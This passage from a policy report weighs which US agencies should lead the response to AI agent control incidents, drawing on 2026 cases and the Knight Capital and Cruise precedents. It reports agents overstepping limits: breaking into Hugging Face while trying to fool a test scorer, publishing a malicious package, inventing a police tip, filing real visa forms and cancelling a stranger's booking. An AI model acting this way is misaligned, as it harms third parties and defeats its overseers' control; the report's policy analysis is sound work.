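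The bill might help incident response most before any trial. If running an agent recklessly were a crime, the FBI could seek a warrant for the transcripts even after the developer had shown that nobody ordered the attack. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop the agent. In an emergency, a judge can act within a day or so, but the agents took only 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters.

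The bill faces political obstacles because Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. It also covers only hacking, so it probably would not apply to an agent that used valid access to send false messages or misuse a payment account.

### The Justice Department's task force

Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force within the Justice Department in a memorandum of 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. The task force is separate from the White House's similarly named Super Intelligence Force and serves as the department's main contact with it.

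The task force organises the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, sorts out overlapping investigations, recommends priorities and writes guidance for prosecutors. Blanche or two of his officials lead it, and its members include the FBI, the National Security Division and the Criminal and Civil Divisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. It also took over the staff and open matters of an AI task force the department announced in January.

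The memorandum is mostly about misuse. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes its concern with foreign states, transnational criminal organisations and "individual or corporate actors engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct". A developer that lost control of an agent would fit the last group only if it had broken a law, which again raises the problem of intent. However, Stephen Weiss, one of the task force's leaders, said the department would press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave. This is the part of the task force's work closest to control incidents, though pressing companies to act is weaker than having the power to order them to.

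The task force may also slow investigators down. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI case and again before they bring charges. The memorandum says this should not cause delay and lets prosecutors skip the notice in urgent cases, such as when they might lose evidence. The National Law Review still expects some delay, and notes that companies' lawyers will have another office to lobby. However, a central office could notice when prosecutors in two cities are investigating the same developer.

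### A break-in: Anthropic's test agents

CISA's approach works well when an agent breaks into computers. During a test, one of Anthropic's models reached the live internet and put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. According to TechRadar, 15 systems installed it, including a security vendor's.

These victims needed the name of the package, a way to find it on their machines and advice on which passwords to change. CISA can provide all of that and warn organisations that might have installed the package without noticing. It doesn't need to know why the model wrote the package, so it could begin before anyone knew whether this was a crime or an accident.

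The FBI could help by linking incidents. In May, someone used hundreds of packages to attack RubyGems, a similar library for another programming language. RubyGems had to stop accepting new users for a time. Independent researchers later connected the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained the letters "oai". OpenAI has said it is investigating. If the FBI had made that connection by July, it would have had a good reason to call OpenAI as soon as Hugging Face reported an AI intruder.

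This approach is weakest at finding victims, because an organisation that has not noticed an intruder cannot call CISA. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began searching its old tests only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If CISA had asked all large developers to search their logs on the day of OpenAI's announcement, several incidents might have come to light sooner. The request would have taken CISA almost no effort, and developers would have found it awkward to refuse.

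CISA is therefore a good choice to lead the work of helping victims of a break-in, and it could reasonably coordinate the whole response if it had CAISI's experts on call. It would still need some other authority to make the developer stop the agent.

### A false police tip in Philadelphia

The incident in Philadelphia involved no break-in. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders. It made up a memory of seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page and offered to be contacted.

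Anthropic was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's report as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". The false tip is probably still a control incident, because the October definition includes implicit limits and few people would think they had to tell an assistant not to invent evidence in a murder case.

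The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, ended the automated testing and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", but found no unauthorised access to their systems and no compromised data, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) reports.

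The false tip is barely a cyber incident under Directive 41, if it is one at all. It was submitted through a public form that worked as intended. It could be said to threaten the integrity of police information, but by that standard any false statement submitted through a government website would be a matter for CISA. The agency's usual help would also have been useless, since there was no compromised server to clean or password to change. CIRCIA would not have required Anthropic to report the incident, and the Hawley and Murphy bill, which deals with hacking, would not have made Anthropic liable.

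The FBI is a somewhat better fit because it works with local police every day and could ask other departments to check for similar tips. That would have been worth doing because the model was choosing pages at random. But criminal law is little help either, because Pennsylvania's offence of making a false report to police depends on what a person knew, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip until September.

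Anthropic said that this and the other incidents it had found "had minimal real-world impact", which seems fair, though in this case that was because the spam filter caught the tip. A more detailed tip might have got through and sent detectives after an innocent person. The police would then have needed someone to tell them quickly that the witness did not exist, and only Anthropic had the records to show it. The company also notified the White House, perhaps because no agency was the obvious one to tell.

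## Defence and intelligence agencies

On 9 October, Anthropic told the White House about the false police tip and several other incidents. The news went to the Super Intelligence Force, a five-day-old task force that President Trump had named and put under the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), Jay Clayton. The DNI is one of three defence and intelligence candidates to lead the response. The others are the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and US Cyber Command, the military command for operations on computer networks.

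All three have secret sources and can reach senior officials directly. But American law directs most of their powers at foreigners, and the AI agents that caused trouble in 2026 mostly belonged to American companies.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force in a social media post on 4 October. Its four leaders report to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

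- Jay Clayton, the chair, who oversees the intelligence agencies.
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Force.
- Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

From the start, the Force has had to review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other failures, according to Townhall (2026), a conservative news site. It must also recommend how the government could respond better, including with powers it already has. Michael will build a system for developers to send early warnings, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The system's reporting form will need broader categories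 than the failures listed above, because a false police tip would fit only under "other".

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for making recommendations. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk that covers three subjects, including "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

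Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a separate working group on the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that Trump and several AI companies signed in late September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) explains that the companies promised to set up internal controls and teams to monitor their models, work with outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. No court can enforce the accord, which Trump calls "morally binding".

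The latest public step was a meeting on 3 December with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines they agreed. The last date in the table is calculated from the start of the 120-day period.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal team, hires an outside auditor and announces how it will stop models entering systems in unexpected ways |
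| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards are in place; each company aims to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance |
| 12 February 2027 | The Force's recommendations go to the president |

These measures might prevent some control incidents, but none of the deadlines is for reporting an incident to a victim or a public body. Clayton had described incident reporting as a central priority in October.

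The best argument for the Force is that it could fill the gap in Directive 41, which leaves the president as the only official responsible for a whole cyber response. A task force that reports directly to him can quickly settle a dispute between CISA and the FBI. However, its four leaders already have demanding jobs, and Trump's announcement did not mention a budget, staff or a duty desk. The Force could decide which agency should help a hospital, but another body would have to take emergency calls day and night.

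### What the NSA and Cyber Command can do

The NSA can work with classified information. CAISI leads only unclassified testing and would need another agency to handle secrets. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, which could help early in an incident. In July, its analysts could have checked whether any foreign group they were watching seemed to be behind the Hugging Face breach. Finding none would not have proved that the intruder was an AI agent acting on its own, but it would have been a good reason to start calling AI developers.

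Cyber Command can disrupt servers abroad, which neither CISA nor CAISI can do. That ability might matter if an agent were running in a country whose government could not or would not help.

The NSA also has a growing role in testing models. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the agency's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director bases this decision on classified tests of the models' hacking ability and must consult CISA's director and other officials. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

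Responders could use this testing to estimate how much damage a model might do, which is useful in the first hour. It would help them much less in working out why the model misbehaved, because a model that is excellent at breaking into servers may never do so without instructions, while a weaker one might do it often.

#### The Super Intelligence Security Center

SISC, which helped to write the October practices, is the part of the NSA closest to the problem. Its earlier instructions were mostly about protecting models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, told the centre and several departments to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. The partners could share intelligence about threats, attack a company's systems in joint exercises to find weaknesses, help to vet employees and improve security at data centres.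 The stated aim was to protect advanced American AI, including from foreign rivals that copy a model by questioning it at length. These measures would help a company a lot against someone stealing from its network, but in a control incident the threat comes from the company's own model.

The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage of AI systems", whether intentional or not. This covers a model that breaks down or leaks files, but it fits the Hugging Face agents badly because their performance had not degraded. The public text never uses the term again, so it makes nobody responsible for responding. A classified annex may do so, but a victim could not consult it.

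The same memorandum could make the defence agencies more capable over time. It orders plans for secure computing facilities and an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. It also directs Kupor's office to start a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help when needed. CAISI has struggled to hire such people, and borrowing them for a few weeks may be easier than persuading them to take a government salary.

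#### Can they diagnose a model?

There is little public evidence that defence and intelligence agencies can investigate an AI agent's misbehaviour. For comparison, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find its models' summer break-ins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It selected 9.2 million for closer review, then used its own models, along with tools for examining a model's inner workings, to find out what had happened.

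Anthropic found two recurring problems in the search. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to cause harm while narrowly pursuing a task. METR is checking this work under an initial eight-week agreement that gives it access to transcripts and employees, who may share confidential information.

The NSA has experience searching enormous collections of data and probably has the computing power for a job of this size. But working out why a model ignored evidence takes different skills from working out which foreign group wrote a piece of malware. The agency may have people who can do both, but it has not published work that would show this. A lead body would need to persuade outsiders who cannot see classified files that it had identified the right cause.

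### The legal limits at home

Several laws and directives limit what these agencies can do inside the United States. The effects of these limits differ when an American company's own agent causes the problem.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. This clearly limits Cyber Command, which relies on uniformed personnel. Pentagon rules extend similar limits to some of its civilian employees, so they may also restrict the NSA, a Pentagon agency under a military director. In July, soldiers could not have searched OpenAI's offices or seized its servers to enforce the hacking laws. The military could have lent experts to the FBI, because other statutes allow it to advise civilian police. The act also would not have prevented the military from helping OpenAI at the company's invitation,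 since that isn't law enforcement.

The NSA's remit restricts it more tightly. It gathers intelligence on foreign targets and protects national security systems, which a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes as federal systems used for intelligence, code-making and code-breaking, military command, or weapons. The NSA's director can give binding instructions to the agencies that run these systems. But OpenAI's research cluster and Hugging Face's servers are not national security systems, and the public websites that OpenAI's agents probed presumably aren't either.

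An American company counts as a "US person" under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, and spying on one inside the country normally requires a court to find probable cause that it is working for a foreign power. An American developer that has lost control of its agent is plainly not working for one, so the NSA could not use surveillance to see the transcripts. It would need the company's consent, much as METR did.

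Cyber Command's main powers apply abroad. Congress has authorised the military to respond to malicious cyber activity by foreign powers, and in 2018 it specifically allowed action in foreign cyberspace against sustained attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. These laws do not authorise the military to attack a data centre in the United States because an American company's test has gone wrong. Such an attack would also make little sense, because the company can switch off its own machines faster than anyone can break into them.

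The DNI has the least direct power of the three. Congress created the post in 2004 to coordinate the intelligence agencies, in response to their failures before the September 11 attacks. The director sets priorities and shapes budgets, but does not command the operations of the NSA or Cyber Command and has no legal authority to give orders to private companies.

As chair of the Force, Clayton speaks for the president, so people will listen to him, but the role gives him no new legal powers. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law authorised it. A presidential order to switch off a company's model would raise the same question of legal authority, unless the government could cite a statute that covered it.

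The limits on spying and foreign operations and the DNI's lack of power over companies therefore matter most in a case like Hugging Face. The Posse Comitatus Act, perhaps the best known of these laws, would restrict the military only if it tried to do police work.

### The visa forms

The Force's first real test involved an Anthropic model that had sent US visa applications to the State Department. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, a department spokesman said officials never processed the 20 applications because all were incomplete. The model had used a public form and had not broken into any department system.

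Accounts disagree about when Anthropic's agents sent the forms. MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, says they did so between May and August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article on a conservative site, puts 19 of the forms in August 2025 and the last in May 2026. Anthropic would have taken more than 13 months to report most of them by PJ Media's dates, but only one to two months by MeriTalk's. The Force gave no dates in its statement, saying only that the events had "occurred in the past".

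Anthropic has described a test in which a model made a mistake like this. The model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form but could not get it to work, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic did not name the agency, so this may or may not be the visa case. Either way, it would probably be a control incident under the October definition, because testers who provide a practice form can reasonably expect a model not to use the real one.

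#### What the government told Anthropic

The Force issued a statement the same day, 9 October, saying that companies had to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent repeats, and that the process was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, described this as a more active stance by the administration. The Force's leaders later added that they would not tolerate late notices or a failure to take responsibility.

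Clayton gave more detail about the instruction in a television interview on 17 October. He said the government had immediately told Anthropic to "assist the entities that have had this happen to them", patch their systems and stop it from happening again. He also wanted Americans to know that the government was "the cop on the beat".

Anthropic's account suggests that it had already done some of this. It said it had notified each agency involved, and it told the Force that the activity had stopped. It also restricted some of its models' internet access during testing. The advice about patching makes little sense for the visa form, which had worked as designed, but it fits other cases in the same report where models exploited basic software flaws to run commands. Even then, Anthropic would need the owner's permission before working on anyone's system, and Clayton could not give that permission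 for a private owner.

#### What power lay behind the instruction?

The Force probably had no authority that obliged Anthropic to obey. It called reporting a national security duty, but *US requires AI companies to report incidents* (UA.News, relaying the Anadolu Agency) points out that the announcement did not explain how officials would check compliance or what would happen to a company that refused. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) puts the word "action" in quotation marks when describing the Force's first action.

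Clayton said the approach built on the White House Accord. Anthropic had signed the accord, but it is voluntary, and its main commitments concern controls and auditors. As DNI, Clayton had no power to give the order. The Justice Department could bring a case if someone had committed a crime, but sending incomplete forms through a public website would be a weak basis for one.

Defence contracts would not have put much pressure on Anthropic either, because the Pentagon left it out of a round of agreements in May, during a dispute over limits on military use of its models. But Ferguson's FTC has legal powers over companies, and he was already investigating AI developers over alleged rogue-AI incidents. A company in Anthropic's position would surely have noticed that he was one of the people asking.

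There is a precedent for turning such a request into an order. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct parts of industry for national defence, to make developers report on their most powerful models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Force is supposed to look for useful powers the government already has, and could propose a similar order for incidents. A company might well challenge it in court, since a false police tip has little to do with national defence.

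The instruction seems to have worked mainly because Anthropic wanted to cooperate. It had found and reported the forms itself, a few months after Commerce forced it to switch off two models. A developer with less to lose, or one that had not reported anything, could have waited to see whether the Force would do more than issue a statement. Clayton seems to recognise this, since he used the visa case to explain why the Force was considering compulsory reporting.

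### Using defence contracts to compel reports

On 29 September, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would make reports a condition of selling AI to the Pentagon. The Vanguard USA (2026) sets out the bill's terms.

The bill would cover a company only if it meets two conditions. It must have, or be seeking, Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI or services that use it. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did. Covered companies would report how they vet staff and protect their models, and disclose known or suspected incidents such as theft, espionage or sabotage. They would submit this information with every bid and renew it at least every 90 days.

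A faster rule would apply to anything that presents an "acute national security risk". The company would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon, which would then have seven days to inform the House and Senate armed services committees.

Contract terms could reach many developers. The Pentagon announced contracts of up to $200 million each with four leading developers in 2025, and made agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, in May 2026. Few developers would risk losing contracts of this size rather than fill in a form. Contract terms are also simpler to enforce than a new criminal law. The June memorandum already tells defence and intelligence officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, which include keeping AI controllable.

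But the bill is mostly about people stealing or tampering with models. The 72-hour rule covers some control incidents, but only if the company judges the risk to be acute. OpenAI might have made that judgment on 20 July, when it learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Pentagon would then have heard by 23 July, two days after the public. As with CISA's planned rule, it would have heard earlier only if OpenAI had considered the takeover of its own server serious enough to report.

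The visa forms and the police tip would almost certainly not qualify. Notices under the bill would also go to the Pentagon and Congress, not to victims, and a developer that does not work for the Pentagon could ignore it. It is still a proposal before the Senate Armed Services Committee. The bill would be a useful extra source of warnings, and Congress could easily improve it by adding control incidents to the list of reportable events and requiring the Pentagon to pass them on to CISA.

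### Should an intelligence agency lead?

Speed is the strongest reason to have a defence or intelligence agency lead the response. The Force responded to Anthropic on the day it heard from the company, and few government bodies could have issued even a statement that quickly. If an agent were disabling power stations, officials would want someone who could reach the president within minutes and bring in the NSA's experts without first negotiating a memorandum of understanding.

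Secrecy helps in some cases. A developer may speak more openly to people who can protect its trade secrets, and responders often need to keep a software flaw quiet until someone fixes it. But secrecy is usually a problem for victims. An agency that learns of a break-in from a secret source may hesitate to warn the victim for fear of exposing the source. A hospital's IT staff rarely have security clearances, so they might receive instructions without the evidence behind them. The public would also see only the lessons the agency chose to publish, as with Britain's NCSC.

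Civil liberties are a serious concern because investigators need transcripts. Transcripts from a closed test may contain nothing private, but those from an agent in everyday use could include its users' emails, medical questions and bank details. Giving such records to the NSA would expose Americans' private lives to an agency that is meant by law to focus on foreign intelligence. Congress passed the 1978 surveillance law after discovering that the agency had collected Americans' telegrams for decades. The June memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, but a response led by the NSA would still raise more suspicion than one led by a civilian body.

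Some senators already want firmer limits on the DNI's office. S. 4615 (GovInfo) would limit the domestic activities of the National Counterterrorism Center, which is part of that office. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton's new role puts an intelligence chief in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Also putting him in charge of the response to every misbehaving agent would take him even further from the job Congress created.

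There is also a risk that people who spend their careers watching foreign enemies will look for one behind an AI agent's misbehaviour. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that Edacheril Mathew, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer, told a conference that the summer's incidents at three AI companies supported his view that agents may carry out future large-scale cyberattacks. He may well be right, but the Hugging Face agents were trying to fool a scorer, so that incident calls for better tests more than better defences against China.

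It would be unfair to make too much of one remark, because Mathew also argued for clear limits on what agents may do. Mathew pointed out that about 600 organisations connect to the intelligence agencies' top-secret network, where one system's actions could spread to all the others. That is a sensible worry about controlling agents rather than fighting an enemy.

The government's other aims are harder to set aside. The Force's first task is to keep America ahead in AI, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". He also wants incident reporting that does not hold developers back. An official with those goals might hesitate to stop a leading American model, even for a week. As a customer, the Pentagon has a further reason to hesitate. The June memorandum says that no company should be able, without the government's approval, to disable an AI system the military depends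 on. That is reasonable in a war, but a developer whose agent has escaped may need to switch off every copy of the model at once, including the military's.

The intelligence agencies are the natural choice to lead the response to incidents on their own networks, because they have the clearances and the NSA can give orders there. If an agent misbehaved on the top-secret network, they would lead from the start, and CAISSI would advise on the model where its staff had the necessary clearances.

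When a commercial agent breaks into a company or pesters the police, a civilian body should lead the response, and the NSA should quickly tell it whether a foreign government seems to be involved. The Force could be useful above that body, where it could settle disputes between agencies and get the president's attention when the danger is great enough. It would need to leave the daily work to people who can take victims' calls and publish their findings.

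## Sector regulators: finance, transport, health and consumer protection

If an AI agent began moving money out of a bank's accounts, the bank would probably call its financial regulator before calling a testing centre or an intelligence agency. The regulator already licenses and inspects the bank, and can order it to stop doing something dangerous. Hospitals, airlines and carmakers have regulators too. These existing roles and powers support a good argument for letting the regulator of the affected sector lead the response, whatever kind of software caused the harm.

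### The argument from place of harm

The main attraction of sector regulators is that they already have powers to intervene. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a medical device, and to tell hospitals to stop using it, if the device will probably cause serious injury or death. CISA cannot give a private company any comparable order.

Sector regulators also have a better idea of what people can safely switch off. A hospital can manage for an afternoon without an agent that books appointments, but if an agent controlled the pumps that give patients their drugs, nurses would need to be at the bedside before anyone stopped it. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reports that some American banks are limiting what their own agents can reach and making backup plans to keep services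 running if they have to shut an agent down. Bank inspectors could check those plans in advance, which would give them a head start over anyone who arrived after an incident.

A sector regulator can also act before anyone knows what kind of incident it is. Its powers over a bank that is sending wrong payments are much the same whether the cause is a thief, a typing error or an AI agent acting on its own.

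Two accidents that happened before today's agents existed show how this works in practice.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software began making trades that nobody had asked for. The software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight lost over $460 million.

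The problem began when a technician forgot to copy new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old trading function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting turned the old function back on. Knight had since moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, so the function kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's request.

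Knight's staff made things worse by looking for the fault while the system was still trading and by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which then malfunctioned too. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its computers had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them.

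Knight, rather than a regulator, eventually stopped the orders. The New York Stock Exchange helped clean up the market by cancelling trades in six stocks whose prices had moved especially far, but it let the rest stand, so Knight had to bear most of the loss.

The SEC penalised Knight in October 2013, more than 14 months after the accident, under its market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said this was the first penalty under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the accident was probably a stronger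 warning to other brokers than the penalty.

The rule is a more useful model than the fine because the SEC only had to prove that Knight's controls were inadequate, not that anyone at the firm meant to disrupt the market. Prosecutors considering the 2026 break-ins have no such rule for AI developers, so they struggle with the question of intent.

The SEC also criticised Knight for learning too little from earlier mistakes. In 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the real market. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders. OpenAI did something similar in July 2026, when it resumed testing after rebuilding a server that its agents had taken over.

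### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary (The Drive, *California suspends Cruise robotaxi operations over risk to public safety*). The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

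California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October 2023, with immediate effect. According to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), it did so because the cars were not safe for the public, Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and the company's conduct posed an unreasonable risk. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the DMV before it could resume driverless operations, but it could keep testing cars with a safety driver. The order was much more precise than the Commerce Department's export directive of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

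The order came 22 days after the crash. This was partly because Cruise had not given the DMV the full details, according to KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco*. The department wrote to Cruise that it had learned from another government agency that the car moved again after stopping. So even a regulator that can halt a company immediately may take three weeks to do so if the company controls the evidence.

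TFLcar's *California DMV Bans Self-Driving Cruise Robotaxis, Citing Public Safety Risks* notes that the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened its own investigation. The two inquiries could run side by side because California decides who may test driverless cars on its roads, while NHTSA deals with vehicle defects and crash reports nationwide. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

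California's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services, also regulated Cruise. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023) describes the commission's jurisdiction as overlapping with the DMV's. Cruise therefore had three regulators in a single sector, but the DMV could take its cars off the road without waiting for the other two.

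Cruise never fully recovered. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. It would be unfair to blame only the suspension, because General Motors also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding.

### Would this work for a general-purpose agent?

The regulators had three advantages in these cases. Knight and Cruise needed official permission to do business, anyone could find out who was running the software, and the damage stayed within one sector. Regulators may have none of these advantages when a general-purpose agent misbehaves.

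#### A licence to withdraw

A developer does not need a financial licence to test an agent that can use a bank's website. The bank's regulator can order the bank to block the agent, but the agent can then try another bank. By contrast, Cruise needed permits from the California DMV to run its driverless cars, so it had to take them off the road when the DMV suspended those permits.

Trading agents are an intermediate case. Finder's *What happens to your money* examined five platforms that began offering AI trading agents to ordinary customers in 2026. All five put the risk of a bad trade on the customer, and Robinhood states in its terms that it does not supervise the agents its customers connect. But a broker's contract with its customer does not cancel the broker's duties to the regulator. The market access rule also covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker, so the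 SEC could probably still hold a broker responsible for letting a runaway agent reach the market.

The SEC would have less influence if no broker were involved. In February, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but sent everything it held, about $250,000 by its own account. This looks like a mistake rather than a control incident, but an agent that deliberately ignored its limits could empty the same kind of wallet.

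#### A known operator

Regulators could tell which company was responsible in the Knight and Cruise cases, because Knight's orders reached the exchanges from a registered broker and Cruise's cars were easy to recognise. Hugging Face knew on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, but it took another four days to learn whose agent it was. If the target had been a bank, its regulator would have had the same trouble identifying the agent's owner, because it has no list of the tests that AI developers are running.

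It may also be unclear who the operator is. A customer might connect an agent from one company, built on a model from another, to a brokerage account. The regulator could quickly find the broker and the customer, but neither may be able to explain what the agent did. The regulator would then need help from the developer, which it does not regulate.

#### Harm in one sector

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, an Australian Medicare portal and several American government websites. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the government websites included those of the SEC and the Census Bureau, although OpenAI said the models saw only public information there. If each incident went to the regulator of the organization it affected, no regulator would see the pattern across them. The SEC would also have been a regulator and an affected party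 at once.

Some incidents have no obvious regulator. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his personal AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a place, so it cancelled the booking of the person ahead of him and could not undo this. A gym booking does not warrant a national emergency team, but the same behaviour on a waiting list for surgery would be serious and would clearly concern a health regulator. The developer would need to fix the same fault in both cases.

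The argument for choosing the lead body by where the harm occurs is much stronger when a licensed firm runs the agent itself, and this is becoming common. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in which 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents. Most of these agents supported human decisions. The firms may not be typical of the industry, but their use of agents shows that a financial regulator could soon face a control incident at a company it already supervises.

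### What financial regulators now expect

According to The Legal 500, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said on 19 October 2026 that firms already required to tell the regulator about major incidents will also have to report serious AI failures and near-misses. She called near-miss reporting for agents both a regulatory and a national security priority. The American practices of the same month leave such reports voluntary.

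The FCA also expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, keep fallback options and know how much they depend on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the guidance the FCA published alongside Rusu's speech creates no new regulatory expectations. Firms may therefore have to work out from older rules which AI failures count as significant.

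More detailed guidance followed in November. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is aimed at financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* and The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* set out its main points:

- Senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand an agent's risks and oversee it properly.
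- A firm remains responsible for following the rules even if another company supplies the agent.
- Firms should work out how to recognise a customer's agent and establish what the customer has allowed it to do.
- Firms should consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs.

The FCA can fine a firm, ban individuals from regulated work or prosecute. It can also restrict an authorised firm's business, immediately if necessary, so it could stop a bank's own agent from making payments.

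A technology company may need FCA authorisation too if its agent arranges credit or makes payments for customers. But a developer that only tests agents would normally fall outside these rules. If one of its agents broke into a British bank, the bank might have to report the incident to the FCA while the developer had no such duty.

FCA officials have said different things about whether the regulator needs more power. In July Sheldon Mills, who led a review of AI in retail finance for the FCA, said the regulator would need greater authority to keep up, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*. In October Nikhil Rathi, the chief executive, told members of Parliament that the priority was to make full use of its existing powers. The two positions are compatible if those powers are enough to regulate banks but not their suppliers.

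A more technical option is to stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit. Members of the AI Consortium, a British group on AI in finance chaired jointly by officials from the Bank of England and the FCA, discussed such "predefined circuit breakers" for some high-risk systems (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). One could have helped Knight in 2012, when its staff could see its positions growing but had no automatic way to stop the orders.

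American financial regulators have mostly relied on general rules. In January 2026 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, warned that agents may exceed their authority and that their decisions may be hard to reconstruct after an incident, but it added no new requirements, according to Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026). The SEC withdrew a proposed rule on AI in June 2025, according to Cahill Gordon & Reindel's *AI Compliance Considerations* (2025). The lack of an AI-specific rule is less of a gap than it sounds, because the SEC penalised Knight under a general rule and would not have needed a separate one if an AI agent had sent the orders.

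### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

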